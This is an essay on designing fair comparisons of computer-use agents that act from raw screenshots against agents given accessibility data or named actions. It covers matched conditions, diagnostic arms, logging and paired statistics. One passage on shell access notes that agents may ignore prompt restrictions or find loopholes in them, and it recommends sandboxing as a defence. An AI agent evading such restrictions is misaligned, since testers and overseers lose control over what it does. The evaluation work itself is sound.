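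Other benchmark designers allow the extra routes and label them. The official OSWorld-Verified results have separate columns for accessibility trees and coding actions. OSWorld-MCP gives agents callable tools alongside the graphical interface, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software. Its leaderboard is labeled "GUI + MCP", and the best agent scored 49.5% within 50 steps. That score doesn't measure clicking alone, but it is useful for choosing an agent that will have the same tools.

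### Will better models make the help unnecessary?

Sager and colleagues expected assistance to become less useful as models learned to point, and much of the evidence since then supports them. Screenshot-based scores on OSWorld have risen from under 6% in the original tests to 86%. In ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels than with the accessibility tree. Failures on OSWorld 2.0 come mostly from errors in memory, planning and checking, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that planning and verification errors outnumber execution errors.

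*Tactile* takes the opposing view that reliable agents will keep needing structured access, because a screenshot often doesn't show what a control can do. The word "Send" in a screenshot may belong to an active button, a disabled one, or no button at all. A better model can usually guess which, but the accessibility data may include this information explicitly.

Timing is a stronger reason to expect some benefit to last. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up keeps moving across a hotel booking page. The agent locates the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Sharper vision can't solve this, though a faster model might. A native press would work wherever the button was, if the page exposed it.

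Structured data doesn't solve every timing problem. Aggarwal and colleagues built a much faster input system that could return a screenshot before a program had reacted to the last action. GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. With the faster system, the model's average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. An accessibility tree read too early would also have missed the window.

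The two positions conflict little, because one is mainly about seeing the screen and the other is largely about acting on it. The strongest models probably need little help to find ordinary buttons on Linux. They may still work faster and more reliably if they can press a control directly or edit a file, and GPT-5.5's heavy use of code suggests that capable agents will do so when testers allow it. Help with perception could still benefit weaker models, as well as agents using programs with tiny or unfamiliar controls.

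None of these results compares how either of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, performs on the same desktop tasks with and without accessibility data. OS-Omni can already run both versions of this test. macOS would be the most informative desktop system to start with, because the best agent there still trails people by more than 25 points. But with only 48 macOS tasks, one run of each version could not reliably detect a ten-point gain.

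## How can the two regimes be compared fairly?

To compare the two regimes fairly, testers should run the same model on the same tasks from the same starting states, and change only what the agent sees and how it acts. They should change those two things one at a time, make sure an agent could complete every task in both regimes, and compare results task by task. Some differences will remain, because a list of controls changes the length of the prompt and many models learned to answer in only one format.

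### Use the same model in both regimes

Even careful studies can break this rule in their headline results. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of operating desktop programs on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Some agents saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, while others typed commands from a prepared library of "skills", each carrying out an operation in a program. Command-line control differs from tool-assisted perception, but comparing it fairly with screen control raises the same problems.

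Both groups got the same instructions, starting states and final checks. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to describe the desired result and, where possible, not the menus or commands that produce it. The best graphical agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent passed 48.2%. But these were different models, as the full results show:

| Model | Graphical | Command line |
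|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

For a single model, the gap is 24 to 35 points, two or three times the headline figure of 11. The command-line agents also ran inside a coding harness, either Codex or Claude Code, so even these gaps may not be due entirely to the interface.

### What to hold fixed

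Testers should use the same model version and reasoning setting in every arm (each condition of the experiment, such as direct control), and record exactly what they were. Every run should start from the same state. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, which agents could operate through the screen, direct function calls, or both. Its software restored the program's saved files before each run, which is faster than restoring a whole virtual machine.

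The screenshot has to be the same in both regimes when it reaches the model, as well as when the harness captures it. In *MyPCBench* (2026), the harness captures 1280 by 800 pixels. The Claude agent shrinks the image to 1280 by 720, while the OpenAI agent uses it as captured. Shrinking squashes the image vertically, so a target at (500, 360) in the Claude agent's image is at (500, 400) on the real screen. A tester who resizes the image in one regime should resize it the same way in the other, and scale the x and y coordinates separately when converting them to screen positions.

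Memory is harder to match, because the best amount may differ between regimes. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B a longer record of past steps in GameWorld, the model's score fell slightly under direct control and rose slightly with named actions. Any single length may favour one regime, so running both regimes at two lengths is worthwhile.

A "step" must also mean the same thing in both regimes. Guan and colleagues included a fourth regime in ComponentBench, a browser tool called Browser-Use that can carry out four actions per step. Its 20-step limit therefore allowed up to 80 actions, compared with 20 in the other regimes. They treat its scores as a reference, not as part of the matched comparison.

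Even when both regimes allow the same number of steps, a tight limit can decide the result. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks was to draw a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent passed, but the graphical agents all ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn, so the result doesn't show whether they could have finished it. The limit should be high enough that few runs in either regime reach it, and testers should report how many do.

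Stopping rules also need to be fair to both regimes. StarBench stopped agents after ten invalid attempts, and it counted missed clicks as invalid, though only direct-control agents could miss a click. A neutral rule would count only answers that the harness can't execute, such as an empty reply.

Scoring should depend on the program's final state, not the route the agent took. Yan and colleagues read signals from inside each program, which also catches events that leave no file, such as a debugger pausing at the right line.

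The checker must not leak the answer to the assisted agent. If a web page stores the target value in a hidden label, an agent that reads the accessibility tree may see it, while an agent with only a screenshot can't. Guan and colleagues kept target values out of the page's text, labels and other readable data, and used software to remove any attributes that existed only for testing.

### Shell access

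An agent with a command shell can edit a file without using the graphical interface in either regime. Testers should therefore keep shell access the same in every arm of the comparison. *MyPCBench* reports its main results with a shell available and separately compares agents with and without one.

Zhou and colleagues relied on the prompt to keep graphical agents from using code and command-line agents from editing files directly, but agents may ignore such instructions or find loopholes in them. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Codex and ran its built-in shell in a sandbox separate from the task's desktop. The agent can still run code in the sandbox, but the task's files aren't there. The tester must also deal with the terminal window on the desktop itself.

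### Make sure that both regimes allow every task

An agent can't complete a task that requires an action missing from its list. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in the sound editor Audacity. All the graphical agents succeeded and all the command-line agents failed, because the available commands did not reliably create the labels.

This problem was widespread. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks used for scoring. When Zhou and colleagues had Codex repair the skills, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best graphical score. They warn that this is an upper bound, because Codex had access to the checks while it repaired the skills.

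The repaired skills also didn't help everywhere. Success on text documents fell from 64.1% to 56.4%, and on web tasks it stayed at 35.3%. Even when the right command is available, the agent may not find it or use it correctly.

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) dealt with this problem in *A Decade in a Day* before testing any agents. They wanted to know whether newer releases of desktop programs are easier for agents to use, so they ran 255 tasks in six programs on four releases of each program. The agents worked through each program's programming interface rather than its screen. The task, starting files, harness, permissions, time limit and checker stayed the same, and only the release changed.

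For each task, Wu and colleagues checked that the desired result was possible in every release, using a method unavailable to the tested agent, and dropped the tasks that failed. Success rates were higher on the newest release than on the oldest in all 12 combinations of two models and six programs. In the mapping program QGIS, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. Missing features can't explain much of that gain, because the remaining tasks were possible in every release.

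Their scoring is less suitable for measuring the size of a gap, because it counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. An agent with a success rate of p per attempt therefore scores 1 − (1 − p)³. Rates of 10% and 20% become 27% and 49%, which more than doubles the gap, while rates of 70% and 80% become 97% and 99%, which almost removes it. A comparison of the two regimes should report the success rate for single attempts.

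To compare direct control with named actions fairly, a tester should complete every task by hand in each regime, using only the information and actions the agent will have. If the named list lacks a necessary action, the tester can add it or drop the task from both regimes. Drag-and-drop tasks need particular attention. In ComponentBench, models averaged 57.4% on these tasks from pixels and only 29.7% with Browser-Use, because Browser-Use's page-level commands could not reproduce a real drag.

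The list of actions can also give the agent too much help. A single "craft a workbench" action, for example, would spare the agent several decisions. Ouyang and colleagues reject such actions and require one basic command per step.

Testers should develop the detector, UI map and action list on tasks outside the test, then freeze them. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues built software that generates commands for agents, and kept two programs out of its development. On those programs, agents still completed more tasks with the generated commands than with the programs' own programming interfaces, but only about six more out of 113. This is weak evidence of a benefit, but far more trustworthy than a gain on tasks the developers had used for tuning.

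### Extra arms that show where the gap comes from

Comparing two arms can show that assistance helps, but not why. The two-by-two grid of information and action adds two more arms, and a few diagnostic arms can separate the remaining causes. The scores in this table are invented.

| Arm | What the agent receives | How it acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Screenshot | Coordinates and keys | 52% |
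| Direct control with a guide | Screenshot, explanation of the controls | Coordinates and keys | 54% |
| Direct control with text | Screenshot, text without positions | Coordinates and keys | 55% |
| Correct clicks | Screenshot | Describes a target, and the harness clicks it | 63% |
| Named actions | Screenshot | Named actions | 57% |
| Full assistance | Screenshot, text, detected objects | Named actions | 60% |
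| Full assistance, true boxes | The same, with true boxes | Named actions | 68% |
| Random, direct | Nothing | Random clicks and keys | 0% |
| Random, named | Nothing | Random named actions | 12% |

**True boxes** measure tool error. The tester replaces the detector's boxes with correct ones and changes nothing else. In the example, the score rises from 60% to 68%, so detector mistakes had lowered the score by 8 points. The apparent benefit of assistance, 60% compared with 52%, already includes that loss. The true boxes should cover only what is visible on the screen. Labels are better corrected in a separate arm, because correcting them here would mix two kinds of tool error.

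**Correct clicks** measure grounding error. The agent writes "the Save button in the dialog", and the harness finds that button in the program's true state and clicks it. The rise from 52% to 63% comes from removing aiming errors. The harness must not repair a vague description, as the grounding model Jedi may have done for GPT-4o. If the agent writes only "the button" and the screen has three buttons, the harness should report that the description is ambiguous and click nothing.

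*FineState-Bench* (2026) describes a related method that tests the same agent with and without a box drawn around the target. This suits tests of single actions. In a longer task, the box would also show the agent what to do next, so the harness should locate a target only after the agent has chosen it.

**Text with coordinate clicking** measures how much the information in the text helps an agent that still has to aim its own clicks. *DSAgentBench* has the basic design, in which the agent uses the same mouse and keyboard actions with or without an accessibility tree. The positions in the tree also help with aiming, so the tester should either remove them or run one arm with them and one without.

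Wu and colleagues did the equivalent for command-line agents. They told agents not to use the commands that read a document's state, but left all the editing commands available. Success fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, so information alone accounted for 12 percentage points.

Giving the agent **a guide to the controls** tests whether it fails because it doesn't know how the program works, which is one possible reason for StarBench's zeros. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions, including menu paths, for 176 graphical tasks. Its success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. For that model and those programs, not knowing the menus slowed the agent but caused hardly any failures. The result could be different for an unfamiliar game.

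**A random policy** shows how much easier a task is when the agent chooses from a list of actions. Suppose a dialog has two buttons, each 80 by 30 pixels, on a 1920 by 1080 screen. Choosing at random from a list of the two buttons is right half the time, while clicking at random on the screen hits the correct button about once in 860 attempts. GameWorld's main results don't include a random policy, so they don't show how much progress an agent could make by luck in either regime.

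A rough correction for luck is

(score − random score) / (100% − random score)

With the invented scores, full assistance gets (60 − 12)/(100 − 12) ≈ 55%, while direct control stays at 52%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to about 3. This correction assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed by luck on every task it can't solve by skill, so testers should publish the raw scores too.

### What to log

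The logs should let someone else work out why each action failed. At every step, the harness should save:

- the screenshot as the model received it
- the target the agent intended, in words
- the agent's original answer and the final click position
- the detector's boxes and labels, and the true box if the tester knows it
- whether the screen changed, and whether the agent was retrying an earlier action

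Saving the click position before and after conversion helps to identify harness errors, such as a failure to scale up coordinates from a shrunken screenshot. In the assisted regime, saving the detector's output shows whether the detector failed to list the right enemy or the agent chose a different one even though the right one was listed.

Asking an agent to name its target may change how it behaves, so the prompt should ask for this in both regimes. Evaluators should also check the written target against the action. *PACT* (2026) separately labels whether the plan is correct, whether the action is valid, and whether the two agree. In one example, an agent planned to press "View results" but clicked an unrelated size option. In another, the agent had to turn on location access, misread a switch that was already on as off, and clicked it. That click was accurate and matched the plan, but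 the plan was wrong.

Exact positions also improve on rules that rely only on the agent's description. Choi and colleagues count a grounding error when an agent repeatedly clicks the correct target area and nothing changes. With the target's true bounding box in the log, evaluators could check whether those clicks missed.

### Compare the results task by task

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once in each regime, with these invented results:

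| | Passed directly | Failed directly |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with assistance | 90 | 30 |
| Failed with assistance | 14 | 66 |

The model passes 120 tasks with assistance (60%) and 104 directly (52%). McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, ignores the 156 tasks on which both regimes gave the same result. If neither regime were better, the other 44 would behave like coin flips and split about 22 to 22. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

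z = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 16 / 6.63 ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1.6% of the time. A tester who treated the two sets of results as independent samples would get

z = (0.60 − 0.52) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.6

where 0.56 is the average success rate. Chance would produce that result about 11% of the time, so the same data would look inconclusive. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard in both regimes, and comparing each task with itself removes that source of variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it requires no extra runs.

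Pairing also narrows the 95% interval for the gap, from 8 ± 9.7 points with independent samples to 8 ± 6.4 points. Even the paired interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, so this experiment would show that assistance helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. A tester would need about 270 paired tasks, or about 600 separate tasks per regime, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

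Published reports should include all four counts, because two percentages are not enough to calculate z. Scores of 60% and 52% could come from 16 tasks passed only with assistance and none passed only directly, which gives z = 4. They could also come from 96 tasks passed only with assistance and 80 passed only directly, which gives z ≈ 1.2. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the method works only if both systems ran the same tasks.

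In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios. They recommend against the traditional "exact" version, which is too cautious, and favour the mid-p version. The choice matters most when few tasks have different results under the two regimes. If seven tasks pass only with assistance and one passes only directly, the exact version gives a p-value of 7.0% and mid-p gives 3.9%. In the 200-task example, mid-p gives 1.6%, the same as the simple formula.

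### Repeated runs

Some of the 44 tasks with different results would probably have differed even if the tester had run the same regime twice. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice from pixels on 278 tasks. It passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result in the second run. At that rate, about 35 of 200 tasks would have a different result on a rerun.

Tasks whose results vary at random are about as likely to favour one regime as the other, so they don't undermine the overall result of McNemar's test. But this randomness makes individual tasks unreliable evidence. Chance might explain the difference in most of the 14 tasks that the agent passed only without assistance, so studying them may not show how assistance does harm.

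The same problem affects long desktop tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs. They also removed the randomness from how three smaller models choose their words. Two became more consistent and one less consistent, but all three still gave different results between runs. Testers therefore still need repeated runs after removing this randomness, and removing it may change the agent they wanted to measure.

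If each task is run several times under each regime, the tester should first average the results for each task. A task that passes in four of five assisted runs and two of five direct runs has a difference of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The tester can then calculate the average difference and its margin of error across the 200 tasks. Entering all 1,000 pairs of runs into McNemar's test would be a mistake, because the test assumes independent pairs and repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

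The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √((V_task + V_run/k) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and k is the number of times each task is run in each regime. V_task measures how much the true benefit of assistance varies between tasks, and V_run measures random variation between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation in an agent's scores in much the same way.

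In the 200-task example, suppose that repeating either regime would change 10% of the results. V_run is then 0.10 and V_task is about 0.11. Five runs per task would reduce the margin of error from 6.4 points to 5.1. Doubling the number of tasks, with one run each, would reduce it to 4.5 and use less than half as much computing as five runs per task. Adding tasks is usually better than repeating runs, if someone can write them, but a few repeated runs are still needed to measure how much the results vary.

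### Move the buttons

A UI map may look better than it is if every test uses the layout it was measured on. To check for this, testers can freeze the map, then move the window, resize it or install an update that rearranges the controls, and rerun all the arms.

This test needs to include direct control, because a new layout can also hurt agents that don't use a map. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the OSWorld desktop that didn't affect the tasks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Suppose a layout change lowers the mapped agent's score from 60% to 31% and the direct-control score from 52% to 50%. The mapped agent loses 29 points and direct control loses 2, so the extra loss from relying on the map is 27 points.

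The next step is to measure the new positions and run the mapped agent again. If its score returns to about 60%, the old coordinates were the problem. If it stays low, the new layout may cause other difficulties, such as hiding a control that the map assumes is visible.

### What can't be fully matched

Even when both regimes get the same number of steps, their prompts can differ in length. With two past steps in memory, the GameWorld prompts for Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 5,627 tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) under direct control and 3,052 with named actions. A budget of 100,000 input tokens would therefore cover about 17 steps of direct control or 32 with named actions. In other tests, assistance lengthens the prompt by adding a list of hundreds of controls. Filling the shorter prompt with irrelevant text would equalise the lengths but might distract the model.

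How long a step takes also depends on the model. In ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 took an average of 23.0 seconds per solved task from pixels and 31.9 with the accessibility tree, while GPT-5 mini took 71.8 seconds from pixels and 32.1 with the tree. Each average covers only the tasks that the model solved in that regime, so the sets of tasks differ. A better comparison of time would use only the tasks passed in both regimes, such as the 90 in the example. Wu and colleagues did this when they compared how many operations agents needed in different releases, because a failed run can stop at any point.

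When the regimes differ in cost, testers can report success rates at an equal number of steps and again at equal spending. If agents with detector help do better in both comparisons, the choice of budget doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking changes, the better regime depends on whether the user is more limited by steps or by money.

Training is the hardest difference to remove. A model trained to give coordinates may do badly when it has to name an element, even if it understands the screen, and the reverse happens too. In GameWorld, 2.7% of Qwen3-VL-30B's named actions were invalid, compared with under 0.1% of its direct-control actions. Testers should report invalid answers separately and spend equal effort improving the prompt for each regime, using practice tasks outside the test.

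A shared harness keeps conditions equal but may suit some models badly. Guan and colleagues ran the GPT models through OpenAI's ordinary chat interface instead of its computer-use tool, and warn that the scores may underestimate what the models can do. One solution is to run the comparison twice, once in a shared harness and once in the harness that each model's developer recommends. The shared harness gives a better estimate of the effect of the regime, while the recommended ones show the performance a user is likely to get.

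*EnvOS* (2026), a test of browser agents, sensibly handles the remaining differences by listing each harness's observations, actions, memory and budget side by side. It doesn't rank its own harness as easier or harder than others, because its agents get a screenshot, page text and a list of elements, which may raise their scores compared with pixels alone, but have only a limited memory of earlier steps, which may lower them.
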